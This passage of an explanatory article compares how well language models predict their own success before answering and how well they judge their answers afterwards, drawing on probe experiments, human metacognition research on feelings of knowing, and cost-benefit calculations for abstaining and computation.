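| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

In all three subjects, the probe used before the answer did at least slightly better than the percentage the model stated afterwards. The probe had the advantage of being trained on graded answers, which the model's stated percentages lacked. Even so, the difference between stated confidence and confidence read from activations was often larger than the difference between asking before the answer and asking after it.

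The distilled predictor outperformed the ordinary probe using the same activations from before the answer, so the ordinary probe had missed information that those activations contained. One likely reason is that the ordinary probe learned only from "right" or "wrong" labels, while the distilled predictor learned from probabilities, which distinguish an easy success from a narrow one. The performance gap between probes applied before and after an answer can therefore overstate how much information the answer adds.

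Distillation closed 58% of the AUROC gap on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% in mathematics, calculated from the averages before rounding. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because those figures average each model's own percentage.

With only 25 training examples, the distilled predictor was better calibrated than an ordinary probe trained on the same number. But it learned from a probe that had been trained on the full training set, so the whole procedure still needed many graded answers.

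The distilled predictors also transferred to new datasets in the same subject. They were better calibrated than ordinary probes for all five models with 500 training examples, but slightly worse for two of the five with 25. They had no consistent advantage when transferred between subjects, such as from factual recall to mathematics.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Kale's comparison of stated percentages holds the model, the questions, the format and the target constant. Comparisons that combine results from different experiments often differ in several other ways:

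- Researchers may have trained one measure and not the other, as Kadavath and colleagues did with their forecasts.
- The scoring targets may differ, for example if researchers score the forecast against the success rate and the judgement against a single answer.
- One measure may be a written percentage and the other a token probability or the output of a probe.
- The prompts may offer different help, such as worked examples or a list of the model's other attempts.
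- A supposed forecast may be a judgement of a draft answer. Kale limited the open models' confidence replies to 32 tokens, which left little room for working out a solution.
- Asking for a forecast may affect the later judgement, if the model or person simply repeats the earlier number.

Even Kale's two prompts were not fully matched. The forecast prompt included an instruction to think about the number of steps and possible ways to fail, but the judgement prompt did not.

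### Feelings of knowing

Psychologists have studied people's predictions about their own memory since the 1960s. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to recall the answers to general knowledge questions. When they failed, they said whether they would recognise the answer, and then took a multiple-choice test. Someone who can't recall the capital of Chile might still feel sure of picking it out from Santiago, Quito, Lima and Bogotá. Hart found that these feelings of knowing predicted fairly accurately which answers people would recognise.

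Kale borrows the term "feeling of knowing" for a model's prediction of whether its first attempt at a question will succeed. But people in Hart's experiments had already failed to recall the answer, and were predicting whether they would succeed on an easier test.

Kale also calls confidence after answering a "judgement of learning". Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) explain in *But I Was So Sure!* that psychologists use that term for people's predictions of whether they will later recall something they have just studied. Psychologists usually use "retrospective judgement" for confidence in an answer already given. Mixing up the terms could lead a reader to compare a model's check of a finished answer with a student's prediction about next week's exam.

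Hart thought that people have a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this monitor to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. According to later theories, people have no such monitor and use other clues to infer whether they know something.

One clue people use to predict whether they can answer a question is how familiar it seems. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports Lynne Reder's finding that people who had recently seen words from a question felt more likely to know the answer, although they were no more likely to recall or recognise it. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and quickly decide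 whether they could retrieve an answer from memory or would have to calculate it. Practising 25 + 39 made people more likely to say they could retrieve the answer to 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen.

Koriat proposed a different clue, the amount of information that comes to mind during the search, whether or not it is correct. In one experiment, people memorised strings of letters and later recalled as many letters as they could. The more letters they recalled, including wrong ones, the more strongly they felt that they would recognise the full string. This feeling predicted later recognition about as well as the number of letters recalled did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.58).

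This theory explains why feelings of knowing are usually accurate and when they fail. Most of what comes to mind is correct, so a person who recalls a lot probably knows the answer. But some questions mostly bring wrong information to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe asking people in Israel which US state contains Yale University. Nobody gave the right answer, 42% gave a wrong one, and those who gave no answer still had an unduly strong feeling of knowing. Forecasts that track a model's output consistency can fail in a similar way when the model answers confidently but wrongly.

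Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two theories. In their model, familiarity acts early and determines whether people search their memory. What comes to mind matters later, and mainly when the question seemed familiar enough to prompt a search. Their experiments supported this when people had time before judging, but not when they had to judge immediately.

A model's forecast could likewise depend on how familiar the question is, on a partly computed answer, or on both. Researchers could try to tell these apart by adapting the human experiments. They would make the wording of a question more familiar without making the answer easier to find, and see whether the forecast rises.

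### People and the difficulty of the question

People, too, may predict their success no better than a measure of how hard the question is for others. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, tested this with 168 students, using questions each student had failed to answer. They compared the student's own feelings of knowing with the share of other people who had recalled the answer, and with the average feeling of knowing among those who had not.

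The share of other people who recalled the answer was the best predictor of a student's later performance, with a correlation of 0.38, followed by the student's own feelings at 0.28 and other people's average feelings at 0.12. Unreliable judgements don't seem to explain why students' own feelings predicted performance less well than other people's recall, because the students ranked most pairs of questions the same way when asked again.

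Moran and Whiting found that pooled forecasts usually beat a language model's own, but in Nelson's experiment a student's own feelings predicted better than other people's pooled feelings. This suggests that the students used some information specific to themselves. The comparison is only rough, because the students were predicting later success on questions they had already failed, while the models were predicting their first attempts.

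### Confidence before and after a choice

*Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) used a visual task to compare a forecast with a judgement of the same response, which Hart's method doesn't do. People saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. The researchers set the difference in dots for each person to give a success rate of about 71%, and kept that difference constant for 200 trials.

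People rated their confidence from 50% to 100% after every choice. Before every fifth trial, they also forecast their chance of success without having seen the dots. They received no feedback during the main experiment and were paid for accurate ratings. To keep the forecasts from influencing the comparison, the researchers left out confidence ratings from trials that began with a forecast.

The 39 people in the analysis were significantly better at telling right choices from wrong ones after choosing than before. Their forecasts were indistinguishable from chance (an AUROC of 0.5). They were also better calibrated afterwards, though overconfident both times. People who were more overconfident in their forecasts tended to be more overconfident in their later judgements (a correlation of 0.43).

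The forecasts had a poor AUROC largely because of the experiment's design. Every trial was equally difficult, and people made their forecasts before seeing anything that distinguished one trial from another. A perfect forecaster would have given the same probability each time, which produces an AUROC of exactly 0.5. At a success rate of 0.71, that forecaster's expected squared error would be about 0.21, all of it from the s(1 − s) term.

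Fleming and colleagues split the Brier score into parts that make this visible:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − discrimination

Discrimination here measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. In this experiment, a perfect forecaster would have no calibration error but also no discrimination, while a perfect judge would have enough discrimination to cancel the variance of the outcomes and bring the score to zero.

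People's forecasts did vary, however, and mostly followed their recent confidence. Fleming and colleagues modelled this with the rule

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest confidence − old forecast)

where α sets how fast the forecast changes. Its average value was 0.23, so a person with a forecast of 0.70 who then rated a choice at 0.90 would raise the forecast to about 0.75. The rule fitted the forecasts better than one based on whether the choices had actually been right. In this task, forecasts thus grew partly out of earlier judgements. Because the difficulty never changed, reacting to the latest trial this way made the forecasts less accurate than a steady long-run average.

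A language model usually makes its forecast after reading the question, so the experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues is a closer comparison. They gave people 20 seconds to work on an anagram, then briefly showed a word and asked whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence after deciding, another after seeing the word but before deciding, and a third before seeing the word.

Confidence was related to accuracy in all three groups, most strongly in people who had already decided. Each step up the four-point confidence scale multiplied their odds of being right by about 1.9, compared with about 1.5 for people who had seen the word but not yet decided and 1.3 for those who had not seen it.

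The first two groups had seen the same word, so the extra accuracy may have come from making the decision or from having more time to think. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is weak (one-sided p = 0.046). People may also have decided silently before rating, just as a model may have computed an answer before making a forecast.

### Estimating a whole score

Students often estimate their exam results more accurately after the exam than before. *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* (2025) calls this the postdiction superiority effect and attributes it to what people remember about answering the questions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether chatbots also show the effect.

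In three of their studies, people and chatbots estimated their total score before and after a task. The three tasks were identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches, answering 22 trivia questions, and answering 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. The two quizzes asked only whether one figure was higher or lower than another, so guessing would get half right. Participants saw the correct answers to a few practice questions but not to the main ones. The table gives the average difference between estimated and actual scores, in questions.

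| Who took the test | Sketches, before → after | Trivia, before → after | University questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

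ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates of their own scores never became more accurate after the task, and usually became less accurate. Gemini expected to identify 10 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. Both Claude models' estimates improved on the trivia, and Haiku's also improved on the university questions, although the gains were less than one question.

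The contrast with people is less clear than these failures suggest. People improved clearly on the sketches, marginally on the university questions, and not at all on the trivia. Their trivia answers were close to guesses, and their confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, so answering may have taught them little about how they were doing.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people use their experience of a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. Oppenheimer makes the same argument in a podcast interview, the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, but adds that it is hard to know what the models are doing. The improvements in both Claude models are difficult to reconcile with the claim that chatbots can't learn anything from their own performance.

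### Why the two studies disagree

Kale found that models' confidence judgements usually improved after they answered, but those of ChatGPT and Gemini did not improve in the experiments by Cash and colleagues. The main difference is that Kale asked about each question both before and after the model answered it, while Cash and colleagues asked about individual answers only afterwards and compared before-and-after judgements of the total score.

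Seeing the answers has less to offer an ideal forecaster of a total score, because luck on individual questions partly cancels out. If a model has the same success rate s on each of N independent questions, a perfect forecast of the share it will get right has an expected squared error of

s(1 − s) ÷ N

With a success rate of 0.6, the variance due to chance is 0.24 for a single answer but only 0.012 for the share of 20 independent answers that are right. A model's general tendency to be too confident doesn't average out over many questions, so an error in its overall level of confidence can outweigh everything it learns about individual answers.

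Gemini's results on the sketches show that these abilities can be separate. After the task, its estimate of how many guesses it had got right was off by more than 13, but its confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.74. That figure is uncertain because Gemini got only about 28 of 600 guesses right. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.76, based on many more right answers. Both chatbots tended to be more confident in their correct guesses, but badly overestimated how many were right.

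The chatbots may also have estimated their scores by adding up individual ratings that were too high. In the two quizzes, these ratings ran from 50% to 100%. A chatbot that rated every trivia answer at 75% would get a total of 16.5, almost exactly Gemini's average estimate after the trivia. Cash and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbots estimated their scores this way.

The models also differed. Cash and colleagues collected these results between May 2024 and March 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Kale used later OpenAI and Anthropic models and no Gemini model. Newer models may be better at judging their performance after a task, but model age doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Kale's older and smaller open models also improved on individual answers. Asking the same models for both kinds of estimate would show how much each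 difference matters.

### Uses and costs

A forecast comes before the answer, so it is mainly useful for deciding what to do with a question. A system can answer it, look something up, use more computation, or pass it to a person or a stronger model. Hart thought that feelings of knowing similarly help people decide whether to keep searching their memory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that people searched longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing, at least for questions they left unanswered.

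When a system decides whether to look something up, the expected improvement in its answer matters more than the forecast alone. A low forecast is a poor reason to search if no source would help. Forecasts rise when the prompt contains a relevant article, so a system could estimate the improvement by comparing forecasts with and without a source, but it would have to find the source first.

An answer judgement comes too late to save the computation used in answering, but it can show which answers to withhold or try to correct. It can also help choose between several answers to the same question, which a forecast cannot. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, and a perfect judge, it can give a right answer 87.5% of the time by trying up to three times and giving the first answer the judge accepts. Real judges accept many wrong answers, as the modest gains from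 Gemma's self-correction showed.

The difference matters most when mistakes are heavily penalised. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, half with a success rate of 90% and half with 50%. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Points |
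|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 700 | 300 | −500 |
| Use a perfect forecast | 450 | 50 | 250 |
| Use a perfect judgement | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Declining the harder questions based on the forecast avoids a large loss, but it also gives up 250 right answers. To apply the 80% threshold, a system also needs good calibration. The open models in Kale's study had ECEs of around 0.3 or more before answering, so a stated 80% could not be relied on to mean an 80% chance of being right. A developer would have to choose the threshold using graded answers to similar questions.

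These scores don't account for computation. Kale estimates that answering a question and then judging the answer takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as making a forecast. At 2.4 times, making a forecast for every question first saves computation only if the forecasts screen out more than 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 42%, of the questions.

In the example, the forecast screens out half the questions. If each forecast takes one unit, the combined method takes 1,000 + 500 × 2.4 = 2,200 units, compared with 2,400 for answering and judging everything. With a perfect judge, saving these 200 units means losing 250 right answers. The saving is much larger when attempts take many more units, as they can for a model that writes a long reasoning trace. If answering and judging took 100 units per question, the combined method would take 51,000 units instead of 100,000.
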